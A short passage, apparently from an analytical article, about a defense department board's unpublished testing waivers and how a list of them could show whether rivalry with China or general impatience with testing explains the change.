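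The department has not published a list of the board's waivers, so how much this has changed in practice is unknown. Such a list would allow a much better test. If the board mostly waived tests for systems meant for a war with China and kept them for similar systems with other uses, that would be good evidence that rivalry was the cause. If it waived tests for office software as well as submarine-hunting systems, a general impatience with testing would be the better explanation.
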